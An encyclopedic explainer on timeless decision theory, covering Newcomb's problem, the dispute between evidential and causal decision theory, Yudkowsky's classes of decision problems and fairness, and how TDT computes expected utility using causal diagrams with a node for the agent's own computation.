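# Timeless decision theory and fairness: problems whose payoffs depend on how the agent decides

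## Newcomb's problem and the rules that disagree about it

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a rule for choosing among options, set out in 2010 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. Most of the rules proposed in this field lead to the same choice in ordinary life. They disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the payoffs to fit the prediction. An agent who follows TDT tends to end up richer in such problems than one who follows its best-known rival, causal decision theory. Yudkowsky counts this in TDT's favour, while many causal decision theorists reply that the problems simply reward irrational choices.

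### The two boxes

The standard example comes from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party in 1963, which he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick published the first philosophical article on the problem in 1969.

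An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it forecast that she would take both. Nothing that happens now will change what is in the boxes, and the agent knows all of this.

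| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

She also knows that the predictor is good but not perfect. Nozick gave no figure for its accuracy and spoke only of enormous confidence in the forecasts. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) puts the accuracy at 90%, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts it at 99%. Even 90% is enough to produce the dispute, provided it means that the predictor foresees the choices of 90% of the people who one-box and 90% of those who two-box. A predictor whose forecasts of one-boxing come true 90% of the time might still miss a large share of the actual one-boxers. To close a loophole, Nozick also stipulated that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to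 toss a coin.

Almost everyone Nozick asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split nearly evenly over what it was, and many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Professional philosophers remain split, with 39% favouring two boxes and 31% favouring one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

### Expected utility and dominance

Both camps can appeal to the same formula. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it, and in these problems dollars usually stand in for utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

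EU(act) = sum over all states of [ P(state if act) × U(act in that state) ]

A "state" here is a way the world might be, such as box B being full. The quarrel is over the small word "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers read "if" as ordinary conditional probability: how likely is the state, given that the agent performs the act? A person who learns that she has taken only box B should be 90% confident that the box was full. A person who learns that she has taken both should be 90% confident that box B was empty. Schmidtz and Wright work the sums out as follows:

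- only box B: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So the EDT agent takes one box, because doing so has a much higher expected payoff. With these payoffs, she would do the same for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Under CDT, an act can raise the probability of a state only by helping to cause it. The agent's choice cannot affect whether box B was filled earlier, so she must use the same probability *p* that it is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

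That last point accounts for much of the appeal of two-boxing. It rests on the principle of dominance, which *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, states roughly as follows: if an agent prefers one act to another both when some condition holds and when it fails, and her choice cannot causally affect the condition, then she should prefer that act. In each column of the table, the lower row is better by exactly $1,000. A well-wisher who could see inside box B would hope the agent takes both boxes whether it held a million dollars or nothing, and it is odd to reject what a better-informed friend would certainly urge.

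Dominance arguments can fail, though. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make passing more likely. Schmidtz and Wright conclude from such cases that an agent may trust dominance only if the probability of each state does not depend on which act she chooses.

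The state of box B depends on the choice probabilistically, since one-boxers usually find it full, but not causally. Redrawing the table doesn't settle the disagreement. If the columns are instead headed "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", neither act wins in both columns, the chance of the "correct" column is 90% whichever act the agent performs, and one-boxing looks plainly better. A causal theorist will object to these columns because the contents of box B are already fixed, so the agent's own act makes the forecast correct or mistaken. Each side therefore has a table on which its argument is sound by its own understanding of dependence.

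Nozick argued for the causal understanding with a story about a man named Joe, who knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease, and the genes that cause it also incline people towards academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father, and so that Joe will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild to give up an academic career for that reason, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. Most people agree with him about Joe. Two-boxers then ask why the million dollars should be any different, since it too is already there or not.

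Some defenders of EDT deny that it leads Joe to the wrong choice. They usually reply that Joe can feel his own leaning towards academic life before he chooses, and that once he has taken this feeling into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about his genes. Yudkowsky and Soares note a drawback of this defence. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's version, the evidential agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

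Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from a suspicion that the choice might affect what is in box B. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on box B. If they could not rule out such an effect, and knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 while two-boxers average about $100,000, they would take only box B. That seems a sensible policy for anyone who met such a predictor, but it does not resolve the philosophical problem, which stipulates that there is no such effect and that the agent knows it.

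### Binding oneself in advance

The causal agent's position looks harder to defend if she has advance warning. Suppose she hears about the boxes a week before the predictor examines her, and somebody offers her a contract that will force her to take only box B. Philosophers call such a step precommitment. CDT now recommends signing, because a contract signed before the forecast can causally affect it. Signing is worth $900,000 to her. Not signing is worth $101,000, because she knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably have foreseen this. She should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the contract.

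If she is offered the same contract an hour after the predictor has left, she will refuse it, even if it is free. Signing can no longer affect what is in box B, and it would cost her the $1,000 in box A. She also can't get the benefit by deciding beforehand to one-box while leaving herself free to reconsider. Once the boxes are in front of her, CDT favours taking both, and a competent predictor will have anticipated that. She needs something that binds her, such as a contract, a trusted friend with a key, or a change in her character that lasts until she chooses.

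Causal decision theorists have known about this for a long time and mostly do not find it embarrassing. Weirich sets out their reply, which is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box, because the disposition causes the money to appear and the act does not. On this view, a two-boxer may deserve criticism for failing to prepare, but taking both boxes is still right in her current situation, and that choice is all CDT is meant to evaluate.

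The reply is consistent, but it means that an agent can follow CDT faithfully and still wish, for reasons based on CDT, that she were going to follow a different rule. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this a lack of reflective consistency, since a reflectively consistent agent does not wish she had a different decision procedure. Someone who thinks a theory of rational choice should have this property would naturally look next for a rule under which the agent takes one box on the day, without a contract and without repeating Joe's mistake.

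### Timeless decision theory and its successors

TDT was Yudkowsky's attempt at such a rule. The agent chooses the output of her decision computation that has the best expected results, counting that output's effects wherever they occur. Yudkowsky uses "decision computation" to mean the reasoning that takes her from beliefs and goals to a choice, considered as an abstract calculation that might run in more than one place. On this view, a predictor who reliably forecasts her choice must have carried out that calculation or something close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares later compared the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which we expect to give the same answer to the same sum even though neither influences the other. When a TDT agent asks what would happen if her reasoning concluded "take only box B", she therefore supposes that the predictor's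 version reached the same conclusion and that box B is probably full, so she takes only that box. A later section covers how she calculates the expected results without also concluding that Joe can choose his father.

Two related theories are easy to confuse with TDT, and on several of the hard cases they disagree with it.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong that he wrote because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. A UDT agent follows the policy, meaning a full plan of what to do after each possible observation, that was best before she observed anything. A TDT agent revises her beliefs based on what she has seen and then compares her options, so the two agents can choose differently whenever they learn something before choosing.

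Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision function that would bring about the best outcome. According to LessWrong's entry on TDT, the 2017 paper left open whether she should update before choosing, and Dai declined to be a co-author because he had meant UDT to be closer to EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, TDT, FDT and EDT agents all take one box. But TDT and FDT agents choose differently from agents who follow the simple version of EDT in cases like Joe's. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Newcomb's predictor models the agent and reasons about what she will do, but the lesion does not, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke.

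### What the money shows

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. David Lewis gave the taunt its best-known form in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that two-boxers never had the chance of a million, because the predictor had already reserved it for the irrational when they chose. He did not think this would persuade anyone who did not already agree, and he called the argument a standoff. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes the winnings of evidential agents more seriously as evidence but still denies that they vindicate EDT, arguing that the success does not generalize to other problems.

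Yudkowsky and Soares think the two-boxer's complaint misdescribes what the predictor does. They argue that Newcomb's predictor ignores the rule an agent uses, so anyone who will take only box B gets the million, whatever her reasons. This differs from a problem that pays people for using a silly rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, where losing would not count against the agent. Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is what she decides, and he holds that an agent who does badly on such problems has only her own decisions to blame. A causal theorist can answer that a rational agent's reasoning determines her decision, so penalizing the decision in practice penalizes the reasoning. The open question is whether the fact that one kind of agent reliably leaves richer is evidence in favour of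 how she reasons or a feature of a rigged test.

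## What the payoff may depend on: acts, decisions or procedures

Whether Newcomb's problem is a rigged test depends on what the predictor rewards. To make this precise, *Timeless Decision Theory* treats a decision problem as a mechanism, a method for computing what happens to each agent who faces it. The computation may involve coin tosses, and it may store facts for later use. It normally also uses facts about the agent, and Yudkowsky classifies problems by which facts it uses.

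### Three classes of problem

In an action-determined problem, the payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except the acts she has already performed. In Yudkowsky's example, Randy can press only one of two buttons. The brown button gets him $1,000, and the orange button gets him $10,000. We can work out his payoff from which button he pressed, without knowing anything else about him.

In a decision-determined problem, the only fact about the agent that affects the payoffs is her decision-type, which is the choice she makes or will make on a given decision. Newcomb's problem uses her decision-type twice. At 7 a.m., the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she is someone who will take only that box. At 8 a.m., she chooses, and her decision-type also determines which boxes she takes. We can calculate her winnings without knowing her name, age, genes or reasons.

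An agent's decision-type depends on what she finally decides, not on what she earlier resolved to do. Yudkowsky recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station. The rabbi thought this permissible as long as he had meant to buy gas when he turned in and only then changed his mind. An agent who sincerely resolves to take one box and then reaches for both is a two-boxer, and a good predictor will have foreseen it. If a seizure might make her do something other than what she decided, Yudkowsky counts the seizure as a chance event that comes after her decision.

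An algorithm-dependent problem is one whose payoffs depend on the procedure the agent uses to choose. In such a problem, two agents can make the same choice and receive different payoffs because one calculated and the other guessed. Yudkowsky calls a problem algorithm-invariant if all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, whatever procedure they used. He thinks nearly every problem in the literature is algorithm-invariant, because the rows of an ordinary payoff table list only choices.

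Symbols make the contrast easier to see. Let *d* be an agent's decision-type, *r* the procedure she used to reach her choice, and *f* a function that is the same for every agent:

- decision-determined: prospects = *f*(*d*)
- algorithm-dependent: prospects = *f*(*d*, *r*)

"Prospects" here means a probability for each possible outcome, so a decision-determined problem can still involve luck. Suppose the predictor flips a weighted coin and fills box B with 90% probability for anyone who will take only that box. Some one-boxers will find it empty, but they all had the same odds.

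Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Wherever the mechanism mentions the act an agent performed at some decision, we can substitute "the sort of choice she makes at that decision" without changing any payoff. For example, "Randy pressed orange" becomes "Randy is someone who presses orange here". The substitution does not work in reverse. At 7 a.m. the agent in Newcomb's problem has not yet touched a box, so no list of her past acts can replace the fact about her choice that the predictor uses.

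### Which agents do best

According to *Timeless Decision Theory*, no agent can do better on action-determined problems than one who follows CDT. Everything that depends on her choice comes after her act, so she counts all of it when she adds up the act's effects. She never needs to pay for a contract that binds her in advance, and she never has a reason to pay to avoid information.

For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows the function *f* for whatever problem she faces. She calculates the expected utility of *f*(*d*) for each decision-type *d* and makes the decision with the highest. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the same expected utilities as an EDT agent and also takes only box B, but she calculates them from *f* without considering what her choice would be evidence of.

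Almost by construction, nobody can systematically beat Gloria on these problems. Any rival also has some decision-type, the function *f* applies to the rival exactly as it would to Gloria, and Gloria has already picked the decision-type with the highest expected utility. At this stage Yudkowsky claims only that such an agent is possible and leaves open whether she is rational. He designed TDT to agree with Gloria on decision-determined problems that the agent fully understands, and with CDT on action-determined ones.

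The guarantee no longer holds if the payoffs depend on anything about the agent besides her decision-type. No single function of *d* then gives everyone's payoffs, and Gloria's method may leave her worse off than another agent. Some problems that mention a simulated TDT agent put TDT agents in this position, and a later section covers them.

Yudkowsky explains the causal agent's losses with another version of Randy's buttons. Suppose that pressing orange also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in Randy's account on Wednesday. Randy knows this, but for some odd reason he cannot consider it when deciding. He compares $1,000 with $10,000, presses orange and loses a million dollars. In Yudkowsky's view, a CDT agent facing the two boxes has the same handicap. She knows that the sort of choice she makes bears on whether box B is full, but under her decision rule she cannot give this any weight.

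A causal theorist need not accept the comparison, because pressing orange causes the loss of the deposit, whereas taking both boxes does not cause box B to be empty. On this view, Randy ignores a consequence of his act, but the CDT agent does not.

### Wishing for a different procedure

Yudkowsky needs to criticize CDT without assuming his own theory, so he appeals to the agent's own preferences. His test is reflective consistency, which an agent fails if she wishes she had a different decision procedure, even when she cannot act on the wish. A computer program that can rewrite its own code might act on that wish, while a human two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance may only regret being the kind of person she is, but both fail the test.

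The test uses the agent's present rule to compare procedures. A CDT agent who expects to meet a Newcomb predictor fails it because CDT itself tells her to add the exception "in Newcomb's problem, take only box B" to her procedure. She would sign a binding contract before the forecast for the same reason. Yudkowsky says he knows of no formal framework for computing the expected utility of whole decision procedures, so one can demonstrate such a failure only for particular problems.

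Decision theorists already had a narrower notion, dynamic consistency. A dynamically inconsistent agent wants one choice when she plans and another when she has to choose, even though the available outcomes are the same. Such an agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes that her later self would decide differently. The reverse does not hold, because an agent may wish for a different procedure without ever changing her mind about which outcome she prefers.

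Reflective consistency is not enough to make an agent rational. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent so proud of her clear thinking that no sum of money could make up for abandoning it. She would refuse to add the exception even if she could, and she would not regret refusing. She is reflectively consistent, but only because she values her decision procedure for its own sake. In a joking footnote, Yudkowsky adds that an agent who always picks the first option in alphabetical order is also consistent, since no decision theory has a name that comes before "alphabetical".

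A causal agent who can make binding resolutions might seem able to match Gloria's decisions easily. Yudkowsky calls this agent Reena. She reasons that she may find herself in the middle of a Newcomb-like problem without warning, so she should resolve now to do whatever Gloria would do on any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. She and Gloria already agree on all other decision-determined problems, so this one resolution would turn Reena into Gloria.

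Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a reason to doubt that she would go so far. They describe a CDT agent who will play a single game against an exact copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite herself as a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If she misses that chance and gets another after the copying, she leaves herself unchanged because nothing she does to herself can now affect the copy, and both players defect.

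The same reasoning applies to a predictor who has already studied the agent. Reena has a causal reason to imitate Gloria only if the forecast will come after she resolves to do so. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection", but they conclude that a CDT agent who modified herself would still do badly in every Newcomb-like problem that began before the change.

### The Alphabetical Box

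Yudkowsky concedes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a lapse from reflective consistency does not always prove an agent irrational, and he gives the Alphabetical Box as an example.

A superintelligence offers a mother two boxes. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The superintelligence will kill her daughter unless she chooses by the rule "take whichever comes first in alphabetical order". It can watch her thoughts directly, so if she takes box A because that seems safer, it will see that she chose by consequences instead of by the rule, and it will kill the girl.

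A human in this position might well fail, because people cannot simply stop thinking about the consequences of their acts. An artificial agent with access to her own code can add a rule that if she faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on one particular day, she takes the alphabetically first without calculating anything. At that time she follows the rule, takes box A, and her daughter lives. Yudkowsky stipulates that this satisfies the superintelligence, even though the agent adopted the rule for its consequences.

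An agent who maximizes expected utility would therefore prefer a different procedure, which makes her reflectively inconsistent on this problem. Yudkowsky does not think this counts against her, because the superintelligence favours one way of thinking and threatens everyone who thinks differently. He would think less of a decision procedure that did not rewrite itself with so much at stake.

He also gives a version without the threat. Box A is now opaque, and it contains $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose by alphabetizing. Alphabetizers reliably do better here than agents who maximize expected utility. An agent who takes box A because she has worked out that it would pay more will find it empty, although she performs the same act as the alphabetizer. In symbols, the payoff depends on *r* as well as *d*.

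The concession matters because the case against CDT in Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In both problems one kind of agent does worse than others, knows in advance that she will, and would rewrite herself if she could. Yudkowsky has to distinguish the two problems without assuming that one-boxing is right.

### When doing worse counts against an agent

Yudkowsky next defines a fair problem as one where he would count it against an agent's rationality if she did worse than other agents. This definition explains what follows from calling a problem fair, but not how to recognize one, so he still needs a separate test. He begins with two conditions on the agent's losses. She must do worse systematically, since someone who wisely refuses a lottery ticket may still end up poorer than someone who foolishly buys one and wins. She must also expect to do worse, so that an unforeseen catastrophe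 does not count against her.

These conditions are not enough, as a medical example in *Timeless Decision Theory* makes clear. About 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, against about 10% of those who do not. A second study then finds that a gene called CGTA makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Split by genotype, the death rates look very different:

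| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| **Has CGTA** | 89% die | 99% die |
| **Lacks CGTA** | 8% die | 11% die |

(The two sets of figures are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can reach 90%, but this does not affect the argument.) Chewing gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it. A carrier who knows these figures will chew gum. She will also know that she is still far more likely to die young than someone who lacks the gene and avoids gum.

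Both of Yudkowsky's conditions hold, but the carrier has made no mistake. The gene would have put her at a disadvantage whatever she decided. She may wish she had different genes, but she has no reason to wish for a different decision procedure, and a CDT agent who thought about it in advance would not want to bind herself to avoid gum. To judge her choice, we have to compare her with people who have the same gene, and among them the chewers do better.

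The gum problem is not decision-determined, because its mechanism depends on genotype. It is not algorithm-dependent either, because a gene is not a procedure for reaching a choice. The three classes do not cover every problem. A mechanism may depend on an agent's height or date of birth, and her results then don't show how well she decides until one allows for those facts.

Defenders of two-boxing may reply that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem can punish causal agents, somebody can just as easily invent a predictor that punishes followers of whatever theory recommends one box. Yudkowsky agrees that this is possible. Call the theory Q, and suppose that a predictor inspects an agent called Quenya at 7 a.m. It leaves box B empty if she follows Q and puts in $1,000,000 if she follows any other theory. Nobody has a reason to leave box A behind, so everyone, including Quenya, takes both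 boxes. As a Q-agent, she gets $1,000, while everyone else gets $1,001,000.

Nothing Quenya chose could have filled box B, because this predictor, unlike Newcomb's, looks at her theory and not at what she will choose. Yudkowsky imagines the outrage if a respected decision theorist argued for theory Q with a table that paid $1,000,000 to Q-theorists and $1,000 to causal theorists. No one would accept such a table as evidence for Q, because it pays people for holding that theory.

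Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting, because for any theory one can devise a problem that punishes its followers. A contest between theories therefore has to exclude some problems. Yudkowsky proposes to exclude only those that treat agents differently when their decisions are the same.

### Two vaccines

Past results can fail to show whether a problem treats equal decisions alike, as another medical example from *Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates. Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week. A few people have chosen vaccine B, and all of them were ill for a month. Everyone who made the same choice had the same result, so the record looks exactly like that of a decision-determined problem in which A is the right choice.

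Behind the record, however, there are two genotypes, and they respond differently to vaccine B:

| | Chooses vaccine A | Chooses vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| **Genotype GA** | ill for a week | ill for a month |
| **Genotype GB** | ill for a week | ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who has tried vaccine B had genotype GA. The lower right-hand cell, for GB people who chose vaccine B, is therefore empty in the historical record.

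If nobody knows about the genotypes, avoiding vaccine B is not foolish for anyone. But if everyone knows her own genotype and how each vaccine affects it, people with GA are right to choose A, while people with GB who choose A give up six days of health. These two groups make the same choice and get the same result, but only the first chooses well.

This is why Yudkowsky applies his definition to the mechanism and not to the history of choices and results. The same function from decisions to prospects has to hold for every agent, even for choices that no agent of that kind has ever made. A perfect match between choices and results in the history does not establish this. A problem can also meet the definition without a perfect match, as when the predictor fills box B for only 90% of one-boxers.

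The requirement also applies to Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent watches a thousand games in which the predictor is always right. A predictor could achieve this record by working out what each person will choose, or by looking for a gene that all the one-boxers so far happen to have had and all the two-boxers lacked. The problem treats all one-boxers alike only in the first case. The claim that the problem is decision-determined therefore depends on what the story says about how the predictor works, however many forecasts were correct.

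### Nozick's coin-flippers

Newcomb's problem as Nozick first published it fails the test because it is, strictly speaking, algorithm-dependent. In a footnote, Nozick specifies that the predictor leaves box B empty for agents who decide by tossing a coin. Suppose one agent takes only box B after reasoning about the problem, and another takes only box B because of a coin toss. If the predictor is reliable, the first agent finds $1,000,000 and the second finds nothing. Since both took only box B, the difference must come from how they arrived at the choice.

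*Timeless Decision Theory* repairs this by changing the story so that either the agent has no coin or the predictor knows enough physics to forecast the toss. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, says that the coin clause "violates algorithm-independence" and adopts the second repair. A predictor that can foresee the toss fills box B for an agent whose coin will come up "one box", just as it does for everyone else who will take only that box.

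One could also try to keep Nozick's clause by counting the toss as a third option, alongside taking one box and taking both. Yudkowsky says in another footnote that anything an agent controls is a decision, and the agent controls whether she takes out a coin. On this description, the predictor is penalizing a choice, so the problem is decision-determined. A problem's class can thus depend on how finely one lists the agent's options. The Alphabetical Box is harder to redescribe this way, because an agent who has alphabetized all her life never chose to do so and would get the reward anyway.

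### Later definitions and the choices they cover

Yudkowsky and Soares later reworded the central idea, defining a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The condition about beliefs deals with cases such as the unknown genotypes, where an agent may do badly only because she does not know the facts. They call this definition informal and say a satisfactory formal version does not yet exist.

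Arbital's *Fair problem class* defines a problem class as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' "choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm". In its example, an offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair because the reason for the choice doesn't affect the payoff. An offer that pays $10 for choosing X because it comes first in the alphabet, but nothing for choosing X out of a desire for money, is unfair.

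The word "directly" means that the definition rules out only payoffs that still vary with the agent's procedure once her choice is fixed. An agent's procedure produces her choice, so her payoff depends indirectly on her procedure in every problem where choices matter. If indirect dependence were enough to make a problem unfair, even Randy's two buttons would be unfair to someone whose procedure led him to press brown.

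The wiki's definition is broader than the one from 2010 because it refers to "policies", and an agent's policy includes what she would do after observations she never makes. *Timeless Decision Theory* allows a mechanism to use an agent's decision-type only for decisions that she definitely faces at some point in the problem. Yudkowsky argues that the predictor then uses no more information about her than an action-determined problem would, since the same choices determine her payoff and the predictor only takes account of them earlier. A problem that pays her according to what she would have done in a situation she never faces meets the wiki's definition but not Yudkowsky's. TDT and its successors can disagree about what to do in such problems, as a later section explains.

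## How timeless decision theory calculates when a prediction depends on the choice

Gloria, the idealized agent in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, knows the function *f* that maps any agent's decision-type to that agent's prospects. She only has to calculate the expected utility of each decision-type and make the best decision. An ordinary agent starts with a description of predictors and boxes, and has to work out what depends on her decision. TDT is Yudkowsky's method for working this out.

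### Why no agent can beat Gloria

The argument that no rival does better than Gloria on a decision-determined problem has four premises:

1. The same function *f* gives the prospects of every agent who faces the problem.
2. Gloria can make any decision that a rival can make.
3. Gloria knows *f* completely, including the probabilities of any chance events.
4. We use the same utilities to score Gloria and the rival.

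The first two premises imply that Gloria could have made any decision a rival makes, and that it would have given her the same prospects. The last two imply that she valued that decision correctly. Since she chose the best decision available to her, a rival can do as well as she does but no better.

The first premise is that the problem is decision-determined, and a later section covers problems that are not. The third premise is also demanding. Suppose everyone tells Gloria that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate, but it fills box B based on the toss of a fair coin. She will take only box B and average $500,000, while a rival who knows about the coin will take both boxes and average $501,000.

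A rival agent can't beat the better option by choosing at random. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between one box and two, and the predictor foresees the result as reliably as it foresees other choices, her expected winnings are the average of what she would expect from each option, so they can't exceed the larger of the two.

We can infer from the argument what an ideal agent would achieve, but not how to find *f*. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) presents TDT as a compact way to compute the behaviour that this kind of argument identifies.

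### Causal diagrams

TDT adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for representing causes. In a causal diagram, each node stands for a fact about the world, and arrows run from causes to effects. A node's value follows from the values of the nodes that point to it and from background factors that are independent of one another.

What Pearl calls surgery is a way to calculate what would happen if a node had a different value. It deletes the arrows that lead into the node, sets the node's value directly, and recalculates everything downstream. For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Someone who sees a low reading should therefore expect a storm, but pushing the needle down gives her no reason to expect one. Surgery gives the right answer because it removes the arrow from the air pressure to the needle and leaves the weather unchanged.

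In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary diagram begins with the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. One path runs from there to the predictor's forecast and then to the contents of box B. Another runs to her act at 8 a.m. Both paths end at the payoff. A CDT agent performs surgery on the act, cutting its link to her earlier state of mind. The act has no effect on the contents of box B, so their probability stays the same whichever act she considers. The diagram thus represents the principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that probabilities depend on the agent's options causally and not just evidentially.

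### The missing node

Yudkowsky thinks such diagrams leave something out. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he argues for this with an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows exactly how each calculator works and what state it is in, but she has not done the multiplication. If she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will immediately conclude that the one on Venus does too.

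The standard rules for causal diagrams don't allow for this. They imply that once someone knows all the causes of two events, and has not observed any of their joint effects, she should learn nothing more about one event from the other. The observer already knows everything relevant about the calculators' past and lacks only the answer to a sum. The rules could account for the match if someone on Earth had put matching letters into two envelopes and sent one to each planet, because opening the first envelope would then reveal an unknown past event that also explains the letter in the second.

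Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display. He uses the term logical uncertainty for uncertainty about the result of a known computation. It behaves much like uncertainty about a hidden cause. If the calculators were slightly unreliable, and two displays showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, the observer would weigh all three as evidence about the correct product.

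A timeless decision diagram adds the same kind of node for the agent's own reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, it looks like this:

```
        output of the agent's computation
               |                 |
               v                 v
           forecast             act
               |                 |
               v                 |
       contents of box B         |
               |                 |
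               +---> payoff <----+
```

The full diagram still includes the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m., because that state determines which computation she will carry out. The new node represents the output of that computation. A TDT agent intervenes on this node rather than on the act, so both the forecast and the act change with it.

She treats her choice at 8 a.m. as determining the computation's output wherever the computation occurs, including in the predictor at 7 a.m. She doesn't suppose that her choice changes a forecast the predictor has already made. The theory is "timeless" in the sense that the output of a computation, like the product of two numbers, doesn't happen at a particular time.

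### The three formulas

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a formula for TDT. With EDT and CDT written in matching symbols, the expected utility of an option *A* is:

- **EDT:** sum over all outcomes *O* of [ U(*O*) × P(*O* | *A*) ]
- **CDT:** sum over all outcomes *O* of [ U(*O*) × P(*A* □→ *O*) ]
- **TDT:** sum over all outcomes *O* of [ U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe) ]

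Each agent works out the sum for every option and chooses the option with the highest total. *O* is a possible outcome, such as leaving with $1,000,000, and U(*O*) is its utility. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The arrow □→ means "if the thing on the left were so, the thing on the right would be so", which an agent works out by surgery on her diagram. "Rest of universe" covers everything else she knows, including the state in which she began to deliberate. (CDT agents also use what they know, although the short formula above does not show it.)

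The CDT agent therefore asks what would happen if she did *A*, while the TDT agent asks what would happen if her reasoning resulted in *A*.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explains why these two questions should be kept separate. He had refereed the FDT paper for a journal, and he complained that Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if an agent facing an empty box would find a million dollars in it if she took only that box. He says that in ordinary English, the natural answer is that she would get an empty box. He advised them to write about what would happen if FDT recommended the act, instead of what would happen if the agent performed it. Yudkowsky's formula for TDT already has this form, because "this computation yields *A*" is to the left of the arrow.

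"This computation" refers to the calculation that contains the formula. Yudkowsky uses a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel that lets a formula refer to itself without creating an endless loop. The agent assumes each possible output in turn, works out what would follow from it, and compares the results. She doesn't have to predict her own conclusion before reaching it, which would require running a copy of her reasoning inside her reasoning, then another inside that copy, without end.

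### Newcomb's problem at 90% accuracy

Suppose again that the predictor foresees the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers by working out what each person's reasoning will yield. The TDT agent first sets the output node in her diagram to "take only box B". The forecast then has a 90% chance of matching, so box B has a 90% chance of being full, and her expected payoff is $900,000. When she sets the node to "take both", the chance that box B is full drops to 10%, and her expected payoff is $101,000. She therefore takes only box B. An EDT agent gets the same probabilities and expected payoffs by treating her choice as evidence.

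A CDT agent uses a single probability *p* that box B is full, so two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is:

| Probability that box B is full | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The CDT agent compares the two figures in whichever row she thinks applies. The TDT agent compares $900,000 in the bottom row with $101,000 in the top row, because she thinks that the output of her reasoning bears on which row applies. A CDT agent who knows that she will take both boxes sets *p* at 10%, so both agents value two-boxing at $101,000. But the CDT agent values one-boxing at $100,000, while the TDT agent values it at $900,000.

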